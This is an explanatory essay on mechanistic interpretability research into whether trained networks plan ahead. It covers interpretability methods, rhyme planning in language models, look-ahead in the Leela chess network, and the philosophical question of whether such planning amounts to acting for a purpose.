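# Planning inside trained networks, and whether it amounts to acting for a purpose

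## The question, and how researchers look inside a network

Some trained neural networks appear to plan. Partway through a computation, they hold an internal state that represents a later outcome, such as a chess move two turns ahead or the word that will end a line of verse, and that state affects what the network produces before that outcome. Most of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a network's behaviour. Researchers in this field have reported such states in networks that play chess or solve box-pushing puzzles, and in language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

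These findings bear on an old question about purpose. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, whose second line ends in "a starving rabbit". If a human poet had written that line, we would naturally say the poet chose "starving" because "rabbit" was coming. But "starving" comes first, and a later word cannot cause an earlier one. Philosophers debate whether an effect could ever precede its cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* recounts, but nothing in a neural network requires backward causation, since every number it computes depends only on its input and on numbers computed earlier.

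Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves or the outcome it is directed at, and many scientists distrust it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who says this is because people equate it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". The essay holds that goal-directed behaviour is a separate matter that science can accept, and connects it with feedback loops, in which a system uses its own results to correct itself. One possible answer about the couplet, then, is that the network has a purpose in a naturalized sense, which requires only ordinary causes.

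A sceptic would answer that there is only forward causation here and that talk of purpose adds nothing. This view gets its appeal from physics. *Reality, Pushed From Behind* argues that initial data, not future goals, fix how a system evolves, although it allows that the language of purpose may still be useful for describing large-scale systems.

One can also accept all of the physics but argue that it doesn't count against purpose, because purpose consists in forward causation of the right kind. The orthodox view in the philosophy of action is similar. It holds that an intentional action is behaviour that the agent's reasons cause in the right way, though Löhrer (2016) attacks this view in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*. Whether a given network meets such a standard depends on what its internal states cause and how. Researchers need experiments to find this out, and they rely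 on a small set of tools.

### From input to output

A network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights and passes on a new list. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they change with the input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

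Language models are nearly all transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running total called the residual stream, which starts as little more than the identity of that token. Every layer reads the total and adds to it, so that

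state after a layer = state before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds.

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions that determines how much information passes from one to the other. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position separately. Barez and colleagues give the induction head as a simple example of attention. In the sequence A B C A B, this type of head attends from the second B to the C that followed the first B, and raises the score of C as the next token.

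In a language model, attention lets a position take information from earlier positions but never from later ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores to probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. This process never produces a draft of the whole sentence. If a model represents a rhyme word eight tokens before writing it, the representation has to be in the activations at positions already filled, where later passes can reach it through attention.

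Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied part of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine combines a network with a search program that tries out lines of play. The researchers left out the search, so any looking ahead had to happen within the network, in one forward pass. The network takes in a single board and gives a probability for every legal move. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares as a language model treats tokens, except that every square can attend to every other. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The network never writes out a line of play, and it need not compute moves in the order they would be played.

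Many researchers who tamper with a network measure the change in its output in log odds. If a move has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Jenner and colleagues report one intervention that lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The same fall would take a move from 99% to 94%, so readers need the starting probability to convert a change in log odds into a change in probability.

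### Reading information from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. To probe for part of speech, a researcher collects activations at thousands of words, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. The probe is usually linear, so it does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts the test words' parts of speech accurately, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

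A probe's accuracy can be misleading, though. Barez and colleagues note that a probe might respond to how common a word is, which correlates with its part of speech, and that a complex probe may compute the property from other information. Hewitt and Liang partly correct for this by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first. Corrections like this don't show whether the network uses the information. It may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

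The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which ranks the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In Barez and colleagues' illustration, a twelve-layer model is given the sequence A B C A B, and the lens might show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and reaching first place at the end. The method assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last layer. This is roughly true late in a network but often false early on, where the readouts can be gibberish.

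A refinement called the Jacobian lens corrects for the change of format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduced it. For each layer, the researchers computed how a small change in the activations alters the model's later outputs, and averaged the result over a thousand text samples. Anthropic says the lens finds, for every word, the activity pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the model.

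### Changing activations to test what they cause

Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run of a network with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites part of the computation, such as the output of one layer's MLP, with the saved version, and checks whether the model now favours "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer shows where the information about the landmark has its effect.

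The second prompt determines what the test can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the patch doesn't change the language or the topic. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language.

The direction of copying also matters. If copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run destroys the answer "Rome", the original activations were necessary for it. If copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run produces "Rome", the copied activations were sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results for the same component. If the answer depends on two components working together, damaging either has a visible effect, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough on its own, damaging one changes nothing, but restoring one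 brings the answer back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of measure and the way of corrupting the prompt could also lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network performs. For example, a language model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads carry the name to the end of the sentence, but when they are ablated, backup heads that were previously inactive partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does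 nothing. A large effect can also mislead, because the activations may never be zero in normal use, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

Ablation can also turn a probe into a causal test of whether the network uses the information the probe detects. The researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the direction the probe relies on, then lets the run continue. If performance falls, the network was probably using that information, provided the subtraction removed nothing else.

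Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activation h, replacing it with h + αv, where α sets the strength. One common way to find v, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with refusals, is to take the average activations on requests that a model refuses and subtract the average on requests it fulfils. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more, and suppressing it makes the model refuse less. A related intervention swaps one concept for another. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step of this kind, swapping the middle concept for a random alternative produced the answer that fits the alternative in 70% of trials.

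Results like these show that a direction can influence the output, but not that the network ordinarily uses it in the same way, since an artificial push may act through a route that normal activity never takes. The strength of the push matters here. Lindsey and colleagues had to apply the synonym signal at six times its natural strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms in place of opposites.

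### Features and transcoders

Researchers must name a concept before they can probe or steer for it. Examining what each neuron responds to avoids this requirement, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that each respond to one recognisable thing.

A transcoder is a tool for finding features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a substitute for the MLP that has many more units than the original but keeps only a few of them active at once. Training penalises the gap between the substitute's output and the real MLP's, and also the total activity of the substitute's units. The second penalty pushes each unit to specialise. One feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, responded most to the word pieces "oglu",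 "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a detector for Polish and similar surnames. When the researchers inspected 50 random transcoder features from another model, without knowing which method had produced each, they found a clear pattern in 41 and none in one; the other eight were doubtful.

Because a transcoder imitates what an MLP does, researchers can use it to trace how one feature affects another. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a fixed number that measures how well that feature's output matches what the later feature responds to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers, which shortens the chains researchers have to follow. Lindsey and colleagues used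 a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

All of this describes a substitute for the network. Barez and colleagues note that when a cross-layer transcoder fully replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues add correction terms to make the substitute match the original on each prompt they study. They also copy the attention weights from the original run, so their diagrams do not explain why the model attended where it did. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the diagrams as hypotheses, which they test by suppressing or injecting the features in Claude itself, and they give most weight to the effect on its output.

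## Information about the future versus use of it

A line of verse that builds smoothly towards its rhyme looks planned, but a language model could write it without representing the rhyme word in advance. This is because of what such models learn to compute. Training fits a model to the probability of whole texts, one token at a time:

p(whole text) = the product, over all positions, of p(token | tokens before it).

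*Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training transformers to look ahead, notes that this is only one way to split up the probability of a text. One could instead start with the probability of each way a line might end, and then give the probability of the words that lead to each ending. Both methods have to agree about the next word, so

p(next | past) = Σ p(g | past) × p(next | past, g), summed over all endings g.

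Each term is the chance of an ending, multiplied by the chance of the next word in lines that end that way.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model has written "His hunger was" as the start of a second line, and the line can end only in "rabbit", with probability 0.6, or "habit", with probability 0.4. The next word is "like" in half of the lines that end in "rabbit", but in only 5% of those that end in "habit". Then

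p("like") = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32.

If something rules out "rabbit", all the weight moves to "habit" and the chance of "like" falls to 0.05.

A good predictor must give "like" a probability of about 0.32. It might do this by holding a state for each ending and combining them as the formula does. Or its weights might encode that "like" follows this sort of opening about a third of the time, without any state for an ending. We can't tell which from the text it writes, however much of it we have. One writer might pick the ending first, choosing "rabbit" six times in ten, and then find words to suit it. Another might pick each word from the summed probabilities and let the ending follow. When this second writer puts "like", the chance of "rabbit" rises to 0.30/0.32, or about 94%. After any other word it falls to 0.30/0.68, or about 44%. Over many lines, "rabbit" still comes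 up 60% of the time, and the two writers produce any given line equally often.

An intervention could show whether a network computes the sum from a state for "rabbit". If it does, deleting that state should lower the chance of "like" towards 0.05, even with the same prompt. If the network has no such state, there is nothing to delete.

### Reading later output from activations

Most early studies tested whether a model's activations contain information about tokens it has yet to write, but did not intervene in this way. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, a language model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New" and then "York". The paper tested whether a single layer's activation at "in" was enough to predict "York" as well as "New".

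The researchers compared four ways of reading a later token from a GPT-J activation. One linear model predicted the token directly. Another predicted the final-layer activation at the later position, which the researchers converted to a token with GPT-J's own unembedding matrix. The other two methods copied the activation into the last position of an unrelated prompt, to see whether GPT-J would continue as it had in the original text. One used generic prompts written by the researchers, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The other used a prompt of ten artificial tokens, trained to bring out as much information as possible.

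The trained prompt worked best, recovering the token after next with more than 48% accuracy at its best layer. A baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens reached 20.1%. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Accuracy on names of several tokens, such as "New York", was slightly lower, at 44%, so these names did not explain the result.

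These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also trained the artificial prompt with the intervening tokens supplied, so it was trained to elicit "York" when "New" was already there. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token exceeded 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%. Much of what the method recovers may therefore be the rest of a phrase that has already begun, and Pal and colleagues did not call it planning.

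In ordinary text, this kind of information also extends only a few tokens ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three newer models to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. But in rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the rhyme word far better than such guessing would, although the word was about eight tokens away on average.

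Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for properties of an entire response. They recorded the activations of eight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, just before the first token of the response. They then trained small probes to predict six things:

- how many tokens the response would contain
- how many steps a mathematical solution would take
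- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The probes beat the baselines on all six, even when the researchers tested them on a different dataset from the one used in training. They also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. But this conclusion follows partly from their definition, which counts any successful probe of this kind as evidence of "response planning". The researchers left open whether the information influences what the model writes.

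Some of these results have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a state that represents the response itself. The researchers had each model always write its most probable token, so the prompt determined every property of the response. The probes measured only how easy those properties were to extract. A probe could predict a wrong answer by detecting that the question is hard, or a long response by detecting that the topic is broad.

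In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen ran a causal test on the animal stories. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They reproduced the original finding on Llama-3 8B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues had used, where the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

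They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's activations at the last token into the first run, at every layer. If the choice of animal was stored there, the model should now have written about the second animal. Every model they tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal did not change. This is strong evidence that the probed state does not determine the animal. It doesn't rule out a choice stored elsewhere, because the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, where a copy of the information could have preserved the original animal.

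Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid the risk that a probe works out the answer for itself. They measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over all values a and b.

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. Activations have too many dimensions to measure this directly, so the researchers trained a compressor that replaced each block of activations with one code from a fixed list. They then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. In each pair, one code summarised the activations over the whole prompt in every layer but the last, and the other summarised the final-layer activation from which the model computes a given later token.

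They applied this to small models they had trained on artificial tasks. In one task, a model continued sentences from an invented grammar in which most constraints come from nearby tokens. The mutual information between the prompt and the later states dropped to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In another task, the model received the connections of a graph in random order and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The mutual information stayed high along the path. On short paths, which had two intermediate nodes, it was higher for the second node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving the puzzle by working backwards from the goal, though they suggest that the later node may just be less uncertain once the model has the connections.

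The path task also let the researchers look for information about continuations that the model never wrote. Each graph contained two correct paths and a wrong one, the decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. When a model had written one correct path, the researchers compared the prompt activations' mutual information with the other correct path and with the decoy. For models trained in the standard way, mutual information with the correct path was 7.60 times that with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times on long ones, which had four intermediate nodes. The same models solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones.

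This is more convincing than a probe that may only be detecting the topic of a prompt. The graph contained the decoy as well as the correct paths, so the ratio suggests that the models did some computation to separate them. But mutual information is symmetric, and it can't show whether one variable causes the other or both have a common cause. A model might compute both correct paths and use only one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within a single setting.

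### Why a readable future is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen use two simple cases to show that a probe can predict a model's later output even if the model isn't planning it. In one, a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at "4" could easily predict the 8 and the 10, because the current number determines both. Yet the model only needs to add two to the last number, so it doesn't have to represent 8 before 8 is due. Dong and colleagues partly guard against this by excluding any property that the first token of the response already determines, but this doesn't help when the first token leaves the later output open.

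The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a harder case. At "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would show that the representation causes the later word, which a probe cannot establish. Hanna and Ameisen still do not count it as planning unless it also helps to cause "is". It probably does not, because predicting "is" does not require knowing the capital of Texas.

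The identity shows that a possible ending can affect an earlier word only if that word's probability depends on which ending is coming. The chance of "is" is about the same whatever city the sentence is going to name, so each city contributes in proportion to its probability, and removing one leaves the total about the same. In the invented couplet, "like" is ten times as likely before "rabbit" as before "habit", so removing "rabbit" changes the probability of "like" a lot.

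Researchers divide planning into two parts, forward and backward. In forward planning, the model forms an early state that represents a future outcome, called the target, and causes it to appear later. In backward planning, the model uses that state to choose the words before the target so that they lead to it. The word "backward" describes reasoning from a goal to the steps that reach it, not the order of causes.

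### Stricter definitions

Hanna and Ameisen require both information about the future and use of it. On their definition, a model that has read n tokens is planning if it has a representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, and it must cause the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning one that prepares for it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" rather than "a" would be a minimal example. The counting model and the Austin sentence would not qualify. The animal stories probably fail too, since the words "small, curious" before "fox" in one model's story would fit a rabbit equally well.

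This definition counts a state as a plan even if it is useful for the next token. Some other researchers look specifically for pre-caching, in which a model computes information that doesn't help with the next token. Whether models do this is a question about what training rewards. A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as licensing. "An" rules out next words that begin with a consonant sound, but most lines of verse could end in more than one word, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that this condition is hard to measure.

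In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) replace licensing with a criterion based on counting. They call planning successful when an early representation causes the target and the words in between increase the target's probability. The target can be a property of a word, such as the sound "-ight", so a model can plan a rhyme without having settled on a word. To test the words in between, they have a model write the second line of a couplet, then remove the first line and the last word and have the model supply the missing word. If it completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than it completes lines written for other rhymes that way, the words in the line make its rhyme more likely.

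The invented couplet suggests that Maar and colleagues are too generous in treating a high score on this test as evidence of backward planning even when nobody has intervened on the model. In that couplet, the word "like" raised the chance of "rabbit" from 60% to 94%, even for the writer who had no ending in mind. A model that has learned how poets' lines lead up to their rhymes could pass in the same way. The steered version of the test gives much stronger evidence. The researchers add a direction for a new rhyme at the end of the first line and check whether the second line leads up to that rhyme. If it does, something at the steered position influenced the words in between.

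It is less clear whether the model's state is about the future. When a model has just read "light", the sound "-ight" is a property of both the word it has read and the rhyme to come. Changing the sound at that position may amount to changing which word the model has read, and any model that rhymes would then adapt. The definition that Maar and colleagues use would still count such a state as a plan, because it requires only that the state encode properties of the target.

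Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tie the state more closely to a particular later word. They use features from a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder but reconstructs activations from a small number of active features instead of imitating an MLP. They say a feature has future-token encoding if applying the unembedding matrix to its direction ranks a token that the model will write later among the top candidates.

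A feature has precursor influence if subtracting its direction at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the text. In "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", suppressing a "rabbit" feature just before "like" would have to replace "like", alter "a" or "starving", and remove "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues say that a model is planning only if a single feature has both future-token encoding and precursor influence.

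They label a feature "improvisation" if it encodes a later token and affects that token without precursor influence. The Austin feature would count as improvisation, because suppressing it leaves "is" in place. They label a feature "neither" if it encodes no later token, although it may still matter for grammar or formatting. They use "can't say" when the target already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it, or when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

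These rules exclude some plausible plans. Since the target must be a token, a feature for a rhyme sound fails even if it shapes the whole line. If the prompt names the goal, as in the graph task, the verdict on a path to that goal is "can't say". Nainani and colleagues intend their criteria to work at any distance, but a literal reading excludes "an accountant", because there is no token between "an" and the target for the suppression to change. The test is lenient in another respect, because it requires the words in between to change but doesn't check that the original words made the target more likely. The researchers also report features that met both criteria even though only one of each feature's ten top-ranked tokens was a future token and the others seemed unrelated to the task.

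Ma and Rui use two criteria to study where a plan resides in a network. A position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the rhyme word from there substantially better than from other positions. The same place is a "causally active planning site" if copying in the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Probes found information about the rhyme at the line break in several models, but patching in activations there had a clear effect in only one, Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that in the others, the line break may have picked up the information by attending to the rhyme word, without any later computation using it.

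Read literally, Ma and Rui's causal definition would also count the last word of the first line as a planning site, since changing the activation there changes the rhyme. But they describe models that depend on this position as conditioning on the rhyme word, and they use "planning" only for the line break, where the model has finished reading that word. This partly separates a state about the future from a memory of the past, although the model could also just be storing the sound there for later.

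Their definition also does not require backward planning. A model could carry a rhyme sound across the line, leave it unused until the last word and then use it to pick "night". Patching would change the rhyme, so the site would count as causally active. The other three definitions would exclude this case because the sound had no effect on the words in between. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that a patched activation, like a steered one, may have an influence that the model's normal activity lacks.

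## Look-ahead in a chess network

When a language model is about to write a rhyme, it is hard to tell whether an internal state represents the coming sound or is a memory of the word the model has just read. Chess largely avoids this problem, because the board given to Leela, the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, does not show the move it will play two turns later.

Look-ahead means using representations of later moves to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues distinguish it from search, which compares several lines of play. A player who examines one promising sacrifice, finds that it fails and falls back on a safe move has looked ahead, but arguably hasn't searched. Pattern recognition requires neither. A player who has seen hundreds of cornered kings may know that a certain sacrifice usually works without thinking through the moves that follow.

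The full Leela engine does search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, and from each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. n is the number of times the search has followed the move, N is the total for all moves from the position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has visited most. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network alone, which supplies P and the evaluations, does something similar to this search.

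Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads and keeps 768 numbers for each square. The value head uses the final activations to compute the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the policy head uses them to score the moves. The policy head computes two lists of numbers for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. It scores a move by multiplying the first list for the starting square by the second list for the target square, entry by entry, and adding the products.

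Since a move's score depends only on these two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. *Chessformer* (2026) reports something similar in MAIA-3, another chess network that treats squares as tokens. Its features for tactics such as forks and pins are most active at the squares where those tactics take place.

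### Puzzles that a weaker network gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, a chess website. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, which opens the file in front of Black's king on h8. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate.

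Early tests on a general set of puzzles gave small, noisy effects, probably because pattern recognition was enough to solve many of them. The researchers therefore discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. This filtering favoured sacrifices. The second move captured the piece that had just moved in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the main effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture.

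The researchers also used the weaker network to choose the second board for activation patching. They made many small random changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king.

### The square of the third move

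The researchers then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, early layers were most sensitive at h6, where the two boards differed, and late layers at g6, the target of the immediate move. Both results follow from how the network is built. In the middle layers, h4 unexpectedly became important, although no piece would land there until the third move.

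The same pattern held across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The researchers compared this with a demanding baseline, the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the changed one and the targets of the first and third moves. That baseline averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

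The square of the opponent's reply was much less important. Jenner and colleagues suggest this is because the reply was usually obvious, or because suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. The main effect also varied between puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the podcast host Filan that effects tended to be large where they appeared, but that some of the filtered puzzles showed none.

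### Heads that carry information between moves

If the network uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, some component has to carry that information to g6. The researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, and L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

An attention head in Leela computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in the head L12H12 was the one that lets the first move's target square take information from the third move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would take a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

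Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", but this refers only to the order of moves in the game. The activation at h4 exists before layer 12 reads it, and the network outputs the move to g6 after that.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. In the knight puzzle, the third move takes a rook from d4 to h4, so they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4. They would leave the connection to d4 open so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences.

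They ran this test on puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move. In 60% of these puzzles, the test lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

This is the best evidence that the network's internal state at the third move's square is about the future. The board given to the network has no rook on h4, but the network's choice of move depends on attention heads that track where a rook on h4 could go.

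### What the probe adds

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to identify the third move from the activations. Given the target square of the first move, it scored each square y as a possible target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1).

Here h_y is the activation at y, h_1 is the activation at the first move's target, and U and V are learned matrices. The formula copies the way an attention head computes its weights. A second probe then predicted where the third move would start. Accuracy on the third move's target reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

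This figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line, so the board determines the answer. The comparison with the random network shows that Leela's computations make the move much easier to read, but it doesn't show that later layers use that information. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often damaged play, but that other changes to the activations did similar damage. He also had no result in which adding directions from the probe made the network choose a different move. In that respect, the chess evidence is weaker than a steering experiment in which a new rhyme changes the words leading up to it.

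The experiments also do not show which algorithm the network uses. It might start from an attractive checkmate and find a move that prepares for it, or it might take each possible first move and evaluate what could follow. Only the first is backward planning. In the second, the sacrifice is already a candidate, and the checkmate raises its score.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know in detail how the look-ahead works, and that they tested only one line of play per puzzle. They chose unusually complex positions, and chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. In the post about the paper, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

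### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. In the knight puzzle, the first two moves end on g6 and the third on h4, so its label is 112. A puzzle whose three moves all end on different squares is labeled 123.

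Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most of these groups, but the effect varied widely. It was strong in 11223 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles. Probes read the seventh move's square more accurately from the chess network than from a random network, but their accuracy was still low. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

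L12H12 was more specialised than the original averages suggested. It mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, especially when the line ended in checkmate. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head had little effect. But within its speciality, L12H12 seemed to respond to the same pattern of captures whether it occurred at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths.

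Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares alternatives, using 609 positions with two good first moves that Leela chose about equally often. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. This should not happen in both directions if the network represented only one line. In an informal test that he described to Filan, Jenner had seen something similar in a few puzzles with two routes to checkmate. Interfering with one route left the network's evaluation high, but interfering with both made it fall sharply.

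These results go beyond look-ahead along a single line, but they don't show that the network builds a search tree. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so weakening one favourite automatically raises the probability of the other. The network may score two lines separately and favour the one with the higher score. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's attention and MLP modules with sparse, more readable substitutes and also report parallel reasoning. They say this is consistent with the design of the policy head, which scores every move at once.

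### Is it calculation or pattern recognition?

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that none of this requires look-ahead. On this view, the network has learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it also learns that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

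A network like this would need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so damaging the activation there would worsen its choice of move. The commenter concluded that the experiments could not, even in principle, separate look-ahead from recognizing patterns that span several moves, because both need the same information and differ only in how they get it.

According to the commenter, the practical difference is how well the ability generalises. If the training games never included a bishop blocking this checkmate, a pattern recogniser would recommend the sacrifice even when a bishop could block. A network that looked ahead would work out the position after the rook move, find the block and reject the sacrifice.

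Jenner replied that these are two ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the trick for exactly those squares, or also for their mirror image. It could learn that the pawn on h7 does not really protect g6, which would also cover captures there by other pieces. It could learn how to block any rook checkmate, or even any checkmate. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are involved in many different positions.

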